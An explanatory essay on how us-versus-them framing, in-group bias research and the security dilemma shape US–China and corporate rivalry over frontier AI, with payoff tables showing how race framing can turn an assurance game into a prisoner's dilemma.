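# Us-Versus-Them Framing, the Security Dilemma and Rivalry in AI Development

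## What are adversarial thinking and us-versus-them framing?

Us-versus-them framing means describing a situation as a contest between one's own group and another, so that the other group's gain looks like a loss for one's own. Psychologists study it in groups of people, and political scientists in relations between states. In AI, it mostly appears as talk of a race between the United States and China or between the companies that build the most capable models.

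President Donald Trump's remarks after a September 2026 summit in Washington are an example of us-versus-them framing. He and President Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The day after the talks ended, Trump told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes his reason: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." He did not say who "they" were. He probably meant China, but he could also have meant Americans who want slower development.

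According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese state media and commentators similarly said before the summit that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Some people on each side attributed the other's interest in talks to weakness, but the two governments still agreed on the channel. Either explanation could be true, since a leading country may well fear losing its lead and a trailing one may well want the leader to slow down.

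### The basic terms

A frame is a way of describing something that picks out certain facts and suggests what they mean. The same summit can be described as a round in a race, which leads readers to ask who made concessions, or as a meeting between two operators of dangerous machinery, which leads them to ask whether each side would answer the other's call in an emergency.

A person's in-group is the group they count as their own, and an out-group is one they see as other. People belong to many groups at once, so the boundary between the two shifts. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, criticizes the familiar argument that if we don't build it, they will, and points out that "they" can be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China. An engineer at one American company could use "they" to mean a rival across town in one sentence and a foreign government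 in the next.

A zero-sum belief is the belief that one side can gain only what the other loses. Sometimes it is correct. Trump put the American lead over China at a year or more, and a lead is zero-sum by definition, because one side can be ahead only if the other is behind. Safety from an AI system that has slipped out of human control is not zero-sum, because both countries can have it or lack it together. The error is to treat everything in a rivalry as zero-sum, like the lead.

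Adversarial thinking is the habit of treating another party as an opponent by default and explaining its acts by hostile intent. It can be very hard to correct because opposite acts can both be read as hostile. An American who thinks this way about China may take a request for talks as an attempt to slow America down, and a refusal to talk as a sign that China has something to hide. The default is sometimes right, though. Suspicion is a sensible precaution against a party that means harm, and calling someone's thinking adversarial doesn't show that their conclusion is wrong.

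### Who "we" and "they" are

The main actors in the AI rivalry between the United States and China are the two governments and a small number of companies. The White House sets US policy, the Commerce Department writes the rules on exporting advanced chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been a prominent voice on the AI talks. In China, Xi and the foreign and commerce ministries make most of the government's public statements. The most important companies are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known American ones. In China, Alibaba has announced a plan to reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the chips that developers in both countries want.

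It is easy to treat states and companies as a single actor. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note that states, firms and researchers run several overlapping races with different incentives. In their model, they assume for simplicity that governments guide the firms. This assumption is reasonable in a model, but a politician who makes it in a speech presents one company's business plan as a nation's intention.

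### Real conflicts, misreadings and useful enemies

Washington wants to keep the most advanced AI chips out of Chinese hands, and Beijing objects. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the move. Neither side seems to have misunderstood the other. Their interests conflict, and would still conflict if each government knew exactly what the other was thinking. They can bargain, or one can get its way, but explaining themselves more clearly will not help much.

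A misperception is a false belief about the other side's aims, abilities or likely acts. Better information can, in principle, correct it. But to show that a belief is a misperception, one must compare it with independent evidence, and people often skip this step. If Trump did mean China, his remark would reflect a misperception only if Chinese leaders were not trying to slow American progress. Xi's public statements don't show whether they were. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes him calling at the White House for AI development to stay "always under human control", but a leader could say this out of sincere worry or as a tactic.

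People also use us-versus-them framing because it gets them money, votes or lighter rules. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public backs it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, it cited Alibaba's superintelligence plan, which is backed by more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this as a typical argument against a pause.

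The same frame can support a request for money. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites this as a sign that the idea of a national race was gaining support in American politics. Company leaders can also use the frame to ask employees to work longer hours. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI team towards 60-hour weeks, which he described as necessary to win the AGI race.

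None of this shows bad faith. Alibaba did announce the plan, and the commissioners may have believed what they wrote. But a frame can be useful to the person who uses it whether or not its claim is true, so the claim has to be checked directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the idea of an inevitable race to superintelligence as a narrative, and argues that so far only Washington appears to be promoting it. Alibaba's announcement is evidence against that argument only if the company's roadmap is also Chinese government policy.

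In practice all of these appear together, sometimes in one speaker's remarks. On 10 November 2026 Bessent said of the United States and China that "our interests will not always coincide", and also that the new AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes both remarks. Ten days later he argued that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is a claim about a threat, but also a convenient argument against slowing the labs down. In the same interview he said that the two presidents' agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with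 competition". These views are consistent with one another, but they call for different responses. Reassurance will not settle the dispute over chips, and toughness towards a rival that is merely frightened can make it more frightened, which is the core of the security dilemma.

### Two games

Much of the disagreement about AI rivalry is about which of two simple games the rivals are playing. In both games, two players, A and B, each choose either to hold back (go slower and take more care) or to race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each player, with A's number first. For most of what follows, all that matters is how each player ranks the outcomes.

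In an assurance game, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both:

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma the 4 and the 3 change places, so that the best outcome for a player is to race while the other holds back:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
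| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither game is zero-sum, since in both, two players who hold back do better than two players who race. In the assurance game, A does better by holding back if B holds back (4 beats 3) and by racing if B races (2 beats 0). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

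This is why the remedies differ. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. In the assurance game, holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is better once *p* is above two thirds, so A needs enough trust in B, but not certainty or a threat of punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better at every value of *p*. Even perfect trust doesn't help, because a player who is certain that the other will hold back still does better by racing (4 instead of 3).

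The remedy in the prisoner's dilemma is enforcement, meaning a penalty that makes racing less rewarding. If any player who races is penalized 1.5, racing against a player who holds back brings 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and the game becomes an assurance game. Trust still matters, because a player who expects the other to race does better by racing too, even with the penalty. Once the penalty is above 2, holding back is best whatever the other player does. Inspections can help in either game, but in the prisoner's dilemma they help only if players caught racing are penalized.

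Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start by assuming, as people who favour a race tend to, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they say, a rival has reason to attack before the project is finished, a loss of control would threaten the winner as much as the loser, and whoever controls the system at home could overwhelm the country's own democracy. They conclude that a state that cares most about survival should prefer that nobody builds ASI. They add that restraint can work even if verification is far from perfect, because the worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less trust each side needs.

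The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Trust is enough for mutual restraint in an assurance game, but it can take a lot of trust. Raising the value of mutual restraint in the first table from 4 to 10 lowers the trust required from two thirds to about 22%. But the decisive advantage that makes the race so dangerous also makes it terrible to be the only one who held back. If that payoff falls from 0 to −10 and the rest of the original table stays the same, A needs to be more than 92% sure that B will hold back. The paper itself gives a similar example, in which a government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it abstains. If the government considers losing control and the rival's supremacy equally bad, it will build.

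Others start from the prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-off version in which the United States and China sabotage each other, even though mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on beliefs. Countries are likely to speed up when the benefits of being first outweigh the perceived risks of hurrying. When the risks outweigh the benefits, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model gives both countries the same information and perceptions, which keeps it simple but leaves out the misreadings that adversarial thinking produces.

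Roussel and colleagues fit both games into one model, in a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Two states choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. If the states think the harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the benefit of winning, both race, and the prisoner's dilemma falls within this region. If they think the harm would be large, both pause without needing to trust each other. Between these two regions, they face an assurance game. The model also includes a lopsided case that neither table above can show, in which the leader finds it sensible to pause but the laggard takes the opportunity to race. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks small, but they argue that it is growing as people take the risk more seriously.

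Us-versus-them framing can turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each player starts to count half of the rival's payoff as its own loss. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − 2 = 2 to each player, racing alone 3 − 0 = 3, mutual racing 2 − 1 = 1, and holding back alone 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. This is the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma, although nothing about the technology has changed. Misperception can also lead both players to race. If A wrongly believes that B would exploit any restraint, A will race even though both would rather hold back, and B, who sees only that A is racing, will take this as proof of what it feared. Good evidence about B's intentions could correct A's mistake, but it would help much less if the two players had come to see each other's gains as their own losses.

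## How does dividing people into groups lead to hostility?

People can count another group's gain as their own loss even if they learned only minutes ago that the group exists. Social psychologists have pieced together how this kind of rivalry can turn into open hostility. People sort themselves and others into groups and favour their own. If the groups then compete for something both want, they may stop trusting each other and start to attribute each other's actions to malice. One side retaliates, which gives the other a real grievance. No step makes the next inevitable, and many groups never go beyond favouring their own members.

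### Groups without a history

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, set out to learn how little it takes to make people discriminate. He described his first experiments in a 1970 Scientific American article, *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, and published the full results a year later with Billig, Bundy and Claude Flament.

The design removed almost everything that might give one group a reason to dislike another. In the first experiment, 64 boys aged 14 and 15 estimated how many dots they saw on a screen. The researchers privately told each boy that his estimates placed him in a particular group, but they had assigned the groups at random. In the second, 48 boys chose between paintings, and the researchers told each one that he belonged with those who preferred Paul Klee or those who preferred Wassily Kandinsky. These groups were also random. No boy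 knew who else was in his group.

Each boy then divided money between two other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group. He could never give any to himself. He had to pick one pair of numbers from a list, and on some lists a bigger reward for his own group meant an even bigger one for the other group. These are six of the thirteen pairs on one such list:

| Boy in own group | 7 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
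|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy in other group | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Own group's lead | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

A boy who wanted the most for his own group should have chosen 19 points for it and 25 for the other group, and a boy who wanted to be fair should have chosen 13 for each. A social psychology textbook from Lumen Learning gives 8 and 3 as an example of what the boys might choose instead. That choice gives a boy's own group 5 fewer points than the fair one, and its only advantage is that his group gets more than the other.

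This choice doesn't require much ill will. Suppose a boy subtracts a fraction *k* of the other group's points from his own group's. If his own group gets *x* points, the other gets 2*x* − 13, so the pair is worth *x* − *k*(2*x* − 13) to him, which is (1 − 2*k*)*x* + 13*k*. Once *k* is above one half, this value falls as *x* rises, so he most prefers 7 points for his own group and 1 for the other. In the two games described earlier, a weight of one half was enough to turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

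Tajfel and colleagues found that the boys' attempts to make the gap between the groups as large as possible had the clearest effect on how they divided real money. Their own group's profit also had an effect, but the total paid to both groups had no significant effect. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) reports that fairness influenced their choices too. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the boys split the money more or less evenly.

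In 1973, Michael Billig and Tajfel told participants openly that chance alone had decided the groups, and the favouritism remained. This suggests that the boys weren't simply favouring people who seemed to share their taste or eyesight. Some critics suspected that the boys were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, since repeated mentions of groups could have hinted at the expected behaviour. Tajfel and Turner answer that few participants guessed the hypothesis, and that those who did didn't always act on it. They add that even if a hint is enough to make groups compete, this doesn't explain why no such hint makes them cooperate. Their reply is fair, but the boys may still have been following a social rule about how teams behave, in which case the experiments reveal less about human nature and more about what British schoolboys had learned.

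Later research suggests that people widely favour their own group, but how strongly they do so varies. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, reviews this research and calls the effect relatively reliable, although most of the samples came from rich countries. A 20-country study from 2025 found favouritism in every country, but much more of it in some than in others. Experimenters can also strengthen it by priming people with loyalty or competition, and weaken it by emphasizing equality.

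Tajfel and Turner argue that people take part of their self-esteem from their groups, so they want their group to compare well with others. They call this social competition, to distinguish it from competition over something the groups need. It requires a comparison that people care about, and the boys could compare their groups only by money. In an experiment by Turner and Rupert Brown, children discriminated more against a group whose performance they could compare with their own than against one whose performance they could not. A ranking of AI models by country is well suited to this kind of comparison, whether or not anything else depends on the ranking.

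### Robbers Cave

The Turkish-American psychologist Muzafer Sherif thought instead that groups become hostile because their interests really do conflict, for instance over a prize that only one can win. He tested the idea at summer camps in 1949, 1953 and 1954. Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave* describes how boys of 11 and 12 formed close teams with names such as the Red Devils and the Pythons, and rivalries between teams led to name-calling, wrecked cabins and fights.

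The famous camp experiment took place in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. Staff kept two groups of 11 boys, the Rattlers and the Eagles, apart for about a week, then introduced them and ran a tournament with prizes only for the winners. By the end of this stage, about 93% of the friends the boys named were in their own group. The staff then had the groups spend time together, which Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment* says did little to ease the tension. Setting problems that neither group could solve alone, beginning with a failure of the camp's drinking water, worked better. Eagles rose from about 6% to 36% of the friends the Rattlers named, and Rattlers rose from about 8% to 23% of the friends the Eagles named.

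For decades textbooks presented this as a clean demonstration, but Gina Perry, an Australian psychologist, went through Sherif's records and traced some of the boys. *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative* (2018) describes her search, in which she was in effect debriefing people 60 years after they took part. According to a review of her book *The Lost Boys* in Australian Book Review, she shows that Sherif abandoned the 1953 study when it failed to go to plan and then suppressed it. The boys in that study had made friends before the staff divided them, and they would not turn on each other. She also shows, according to the review, that the research team engineered the groups' behaviour at Robbers Cave through its interventions.

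Robbers Cave is therefore weak evidence that competition is enough to make groups hate each other, and the camp that Sherif suppressed is evidence against it. The theory could still be right, as Dublin Review of Books' *Them and Us* (2018) points out, and Tajfel and Turner cite much other research that supports it. Perry's findings also suggest a different lesson from Sherif's. The adults in charge wanted a conflict and worked to create one until they succeeded, as politicians and executives can also do.

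### Favouring one's own is not hatred

A boy who picks 8 and 3 may want his own group ahead without wishing any harm to the other. These motives are often hard to tell apart in ordinary life, because the same act helps one group and hurts another. For example, a manager who hires a friend turns down a stranger, but may have nothing against the stranger.

Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argues that attachment to one's own group and hostility to others have separate causes. She and Donald Campbell had studied 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost all of them rated themselves above the others for qualities such as honesty and friendliness, but the correlation between how highly a group thought of itself and how much distance it wanted from other groups was essentially zero. One interviewee said, "we have our ways and they have their ways." Brewer also notes that most of the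 bias in minimal groups disappears when people hand out penalties instead of rewards. People readily give their own side more but are reluctant to punish the other side.

In her account, groups exist mainly because people need to cooperate but trusting everyone is too risky. A group limits that risk, and it doesn't need an enemy to do so. Members help one another, including members they have never met, because they expect the same in return.

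In *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (2008), Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv describe a game they designed to separate the two motives. In a simple version of such a game, there are two groups of three people, and each person has one token. A person who keeps the token gets 2 points. A person who puts it into a shared pool earns 1 point for each member of their group, including themselves, so the giver gets one point less but the group gets one more in total. There are two pools. One only helps the giver's group, and the other also takes a point from every member of the rival group. If everyone uses the first pool, each person ends up with 3 points. If everyone uses the second, each person gains 3 and loses 3 and ends up with none, which is worse than the 2 points they would have had by keeping their token.

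*"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) reports that players contributed about 30% to the harmful pool when it was the only one available, but only about 6% when they could also choose the harmless one. It also reports that a later experiment with repeated rounds gave similar results, even after a period in which players had no harmless option.

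A meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu (2014) supports the same view. They combined 212 results from experiments on cooperation and found that people cooperate somewhat more with their own group, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. If one person dealt with their own group and another with an out-group, the first would cooperate more about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap came mostly from extra generosity towards the in-group, since people treated out-group members about as well as strangers whose group they didn't know.

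In Halevy and colleagues' game, most of the harm stopped when players got a way to help their own side without hurting the other, which suggests that hostility wasn't their main motive. Rivals don't always have that option. A government that believes its safety depends on staying ahead may see no way to protect its citizens without harming its rival, and its officials can do a lot of damage even if they don't hate anyone.

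Weisel and Böhm also suspected that groups invented in a laboratory meant too little to people to provoke hatred, so they ran the game online with 395 fans of four German football clubs, including Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, whose rivalry is one of the fiercest in the league. They then repeated it with supporters of political parties. People were still generally reluctant to harm the other side, unless they opposed its moral convictions. When another version of the game let players help the rival group at no extra cost, those with stronger enmity were less willing to do so. These results may understate what people do when more is at stake, since the football fans were playing for €40 each and only six of them, picked at random, were paid.

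### When favouritism turns into distrust

According to Brewer, not trusting people can easily turn into actively distrusting them. One cause is a threat, real or imagined. In a study she cites by John Duckitt and Thobi Mphuthing, Black South Africans who identified more strongly with their own group also felt more negative about Afrikaners, with whom they saw themselves in conflict, but not about English-speaking whites. Another cause is a sense of moral superiority, since a group that takes its own customs for universal moral rules will look down on people who don't follow them. Brewer stresses that groups can despise each other for generations without fighting, as long as they keep their distance, and that the danger comes when something forces them together.

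This makes her doubt that a common goal will usually reconcile rival groups, as it did at Robbers Cave. Members of one group can usually rely on each other when a common danger appears. But two separate groups that suddenly have to cooperate are reminded that they have no reason to trust each other, and each worries that the other will take advantage. If they already fear or despise each other, they may blame each other for the threat too. So a shared fear of losing control of AI might bring two governments together, but it could also lead them to argue about whose systems are dangerous.

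Groups also seem to behave worse than the people in them. In 2003, Tim Wildschut, Chester Insko and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons between pairs of individuals and pairs of groups playing games like the prisoner's dilemma, and found that groups generally competed more. They attribute this to fear and greed. People expect a group to be greedier than an individual, so they defend themselves in advance. When members talk a decision over, they can also encourage each other to go for the larger payoff and tell themselves they are doing it for the team.

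Hostility that comes from fear needs a different remedy from hostility that comes from greed. A fearful group is in something like an assurance game, so it would cooperate if it trusted the other group to cooperate too. Trust wouldn't be enough for a greedy group, because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, it would gain more by exploiting the other group's cooperation.

### Reading hatred into the other side

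Once people distrust a group, they tend to explain its behaviour in a way that sustains the distrust. Psychologists call one form of this the ultimate attribution error. People attribute the other group's bad acts to its character but assume their own group had reasons for acting badly. They do the reverse with good acts, crediting their own group's character and treating the other group's kindness as an exception or a response to circumstances.

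In 2014, Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges found a pattern that closely fits Brewer's distinction. They asked 995 Israelis, 1,266 Palestinians and 661 American Democrats and Republicans why each side took part in their conflict. People said that their own side acted more out of love for its members than out of hatred for the other, and that the other side acted more out of hatred. The researchers call this the motive attribution asymmetry. The two sides' accounts contradict each other, so somebody must be wrong, but the survey can't establish whether people are too harsh on their opponents, too kind to themselves, or both. Either way, few people see much point in negotiating with a group they believe hates them. Israelis who showed more of this bias were also more pessimistic about a settlement.

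People also misjudge what the other side thinks of them. Psychologists call these beliefs meta-perceptions. Jeffrey Lees and Mina Cikara (2020) studied them in seven experiments and a survey, with 4,282 participants. In the political experiments, they asked Democrats and Republicans how they would feel about something the other party did, and how they thought the other party would feel if the roles were reversed. People consistently expected more disapproval than the other side reported. This happened when the groups were competing but not when they were cooperating. People whose guesses were furthest off were also more likely to think the other party was deliberately obstructive, but this belief weakened when the researchers told them how the other party had actually answered.

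Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated two of these experiments in 2021 with 10,207 people in 26 countries and found broadly the same thing. This is unusually strong support for a finding in social psychology. But it concerns divisions within countries, and only separate experiments with Americans and Chinese can show how the two publics judge each other. The real answers were also self-reported, so some people may have hidden how hostile they felt.

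### The same game under another name

In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) tested how much the name of a game alone affects how people play it. American college students played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Some were told it was called the Wall Street Game and others the Community Game, but everything else, including the payoffs, was the same. About a third of the players cooperated in the first round of the Wall Street Game, compared with about two thirds in the Community Game, and the difference lasted through the later rounds.

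People who knew the students had predicted which of them would cooperate, but players with a reputation for cooperating did so no more often than those with a reputation for selfishness. The people making the predictions also greatly underestimated the effect of the name. An experiment with Israeli pilots, whose instructors made the predictions, gave the same results.

The word "community" might increase cooperation by making people want to cooperate, or by making them expect the other player to. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues separated these explanations in 2012 with a Community Game and a Stock Market Game. The name again made a difference when both players chose at the same time, but not when only one of them had a choice or when the second player could see what the first had done. This suggests that the name mainly changes expectations. Many people are happy to cooperate if the other player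 does. For them, a game with the monetary payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is an assurance game, and anything that makes them doubt the other player can lead them to defect.

An official could therefore find talk of an AI "race" silly and still act on it, if they expect the other side to take it seriously. By the same reasoning, the word should matter less when each side can see what the other is doing.

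In repeated games, people who expect others to compete can provoke them into competing. Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski reported in 1970 on games that brought cooperative and competitive people together. The cooperative players soon began to defect in self-defence. The competitive players took this as evidence that most people are competitive, and did not notice how much they had provoked it. Hostility can then continue without any misperception, because each side has really been harmed by the other.

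### From schoolboys to governments

These experiments are useful because researchers control what differs between one set of participants and another. If cooperation halves when only the name of a game changes, the name caused the drop. Historical cases don't allow such a clean comparison, because leaders who speak of a race usually have other reasons to hurry.

The experiments can't show how large these effects are in a foreign ministry or a company boardroom. Governments have intelligence agencies, and diplomats who have dealt with the same counterparts for years, who could correct mistaken beliefs that a student in a one-hour experiment would never question. They could also reinforce such beliefs if analysts learn that nobody gets blamed for overestimating a threat. Wildschut and Insko's work is a reason not to assume that a committee will be calmer than its members, but their groups were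 small and had no experts to consult.

Tajfel and Turner argue that people treat each other as members of opposing groups most readily when they believe they can't move from one group to the other. An engineer at one American AI company can take a job at another, and may have former colleagues there, but a Chinese official can't go to work for the US government. The theory therefore implies that hatred should be harder to sustain between companies than between countries, although companies that compete for the same customers can race without hating each other.

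The most important limit of the minimal-group experiments is that Tajfel removed every real conflict of interest, to show that people could discriminate without one. They did, but we cannot infer from this that rivals outside the laboratory have no real conflict, or work out how much of their hostility would remain if they understood each other perfectly. Lees and Cikara could check Democrats' beliefs about Republicans by asking Republicans, but a government has to guess at its rival's intentions, because a hostile rival would also claim to be peaceful.

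## Why do states that only want security end up threatening each other?

A government with no plans to attack anyone still has to prepare for a neighbour that might. No higher authority will protect it, so it usually arms. The neighbour then has to guess what the arms are for, and it may arm too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind.

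Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a 1903 British army memo about whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The officer who wrote it reasoned that if only Britain built a railway, Britain would gain a defensive advantage, but if only Russia built one to the same place, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a lot of money to be no better off. He concluded in favour of building. He never mentioned that neither country might build, which would have given Britain the same security without the expense.

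### Fear without an aggressor

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) starts from anarchy, which in this field means only that no authority stands above states. In his account, groups that live side by side without such an authority worry that others will attack or dominate them. They gather power to be safe, which makes the others less safe and leads those others to prepare for the worst, even if no one is malicious or mistaken.

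Peaceful governments can rarely reassure each other just by explaining their intentions. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, give two reasons. First, weapons are ambiguous because even defensive equipment can help an attacker, as a shield lets a soldier use his sword more safely. For this reason Russian and Chinese planners have distrusted American missile defences, which could protect the United States from retaliation after it had struck first. Second, no government can know what another's leaders are thinking, and those leaders may be lying. Jervis adds that even a correct judgement of their intentions can become outdated, because leaders can't bind their successors.

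A government has to decide what its rival's weapons are for and how to respond. Confronting a peaceful rival out of mistaken suspicion creates hostility that neither side wanted, while trusting a hostile one leaves the government open to coercion.

The English historian Herbert Butterfield developed much the same idea at about the same time, in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950) and a book the following year. He called it Hobbesian fear, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. He emphasized that people can't feel the other side's fear from the inside. I know that I mean you no harm, so I find it hard to imagine that you are afraid of me, and your demands for guarantees look unreasonable or sinister.

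According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (Wheeler, 2008), Butterfield saw no prospect that statesmen would overcome their mutual suspicion, whereas Herz thought they could reduce it by learning to see themselves as their rivals saw them. Butterfield expected historians to work out the truth once the fighting was over. Booth and Wheeler point out that even this now looks optimistic, since historians with full archives still disagree about what each side wanted.

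### The mistake that Jervis added

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* and in the 1978 article, the American political scientist Robert Jervis stressed an error that makes the dilemma much worse. A government that knows its own aims are defensive assumes that its rival knows this too, and so has no reason to object to its weapons. When the rival does object, the government concludes that the rival must have hostile plans.

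Jervis found this reasoning in a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and said that any nation that claimed to be its target should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Connally then compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. Soviet leaders might have objected because they were planning an attack, because they feared one, or because a Western alliance would limit their influence. Acheson's argument treated any objection as a sign of guilt, so it could not help him tell these motives apart.

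People can unlearn the error, at least partly. Jervis cites a survey from the 1970s in which 36% of American military officers considered Soviet motives mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been divided over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or only to expand.

Leaders who don't understand the security dilemma tend to buy too many weapons, Jervis argues, because they think money is the only cost. More arms don't always make a state safer, so a government that understands the dilemma has to consider what its rival will build in return before it builds more as a precaution.

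### How much trust restraint takes

In the earlier assurance game, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, restraint makes sense only if the chance *p* that the rival holds back is at least two thirds.

Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival will hold back at 75%. Restraint is worth 3 to it on average and racing 2.75, so it holds back. Then its newspapers and politicians spend a year describing the relationship as a race, and its estimate falls to 60%. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races, although nobody's aims have changed. The rival sees only the new weapons and lowers its own estimate. A fall of 15 percentage points seems plausible, given how much the Wall Street Game's name alone changed what students did, though a government has more information than a name.

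The threshold depends on how much a state would lose by misjudging its rival. By holding back instead of racing, the state loses 2 points if the rival races (0 instead of 2) and gains 1 if the rival holds back (4 instead of 3). The trust required is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 2/(2 + 1), about 67%. If the state were less vulnerable, so that holding back alone left it with 1 point instead of 0, the threshold would fall to one half and 60% trust would be enough.

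Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly, and he illustrates this by comparing Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could wait until an aggressor had shown itself. Austria had strong powers all around it and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long. Its foreign minister, Metternich, claimed a right to interfere in the internal affairs of smaller states. Austria was more threatening to its neighbours than Britain was because it was more vulnerable.

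The error in Acheson's reasoning can also be shown with numbers. Suppose a government thinks there is a 75% chance that its rival only wants security. It builds missiles, and the rival builds some in reply. If the government expected a peaceful rival to reply only 20% of the time and an aggressive one 90% of the time, the reply should lower its estimate to 40%. But a peaceful rival may well build missiles because it is frightened. If the government recognizes this and expects a peaceful rival to reply 80% of the time, its estimate should fall only to about 73%.

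The American political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory on this kind of reasoning in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He defines trusting a state as believing that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, which means that it has the preferences of an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Even a trustworthy state may race if it doesn't trust you. If there is a 90% chance that a rival is trustworthy, and an 80% chance that a trustworthy rival will trust you enough to hold back, the chance of restraint is 72%, just above the threshold. If the second figure drops to 70%, the chance of restraint falls to 63% and racing becomes the better choice, even though you still think there is a 90% chance that your rival is trustworthy.

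Kydd's theory also challenges the view that most conflicts come from misunderstanding. In his theory, states learn from each other's behaviour, and trustworthy states can make gestures that would require an aggressor to give up too much. He concludes that lasting mistrust is more likely to be justified than not. The weight of this conclusion depends on how well real governments learn, since a government that reasons as Acheson did will learn the wrong lesson from each reaction it provokes.

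### When defence is easier than attack

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends mainly on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell the two apart.

Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. One measure of this is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If the figure is 50 cents and one side adds $100 million, the other responds with $50 million, the first with $25 million, and the increases keep shrinking as total new spending approaches $200 million. If the figure is $1.20, the increases grow from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million, and continue growing until one side runs out of money or attacks.

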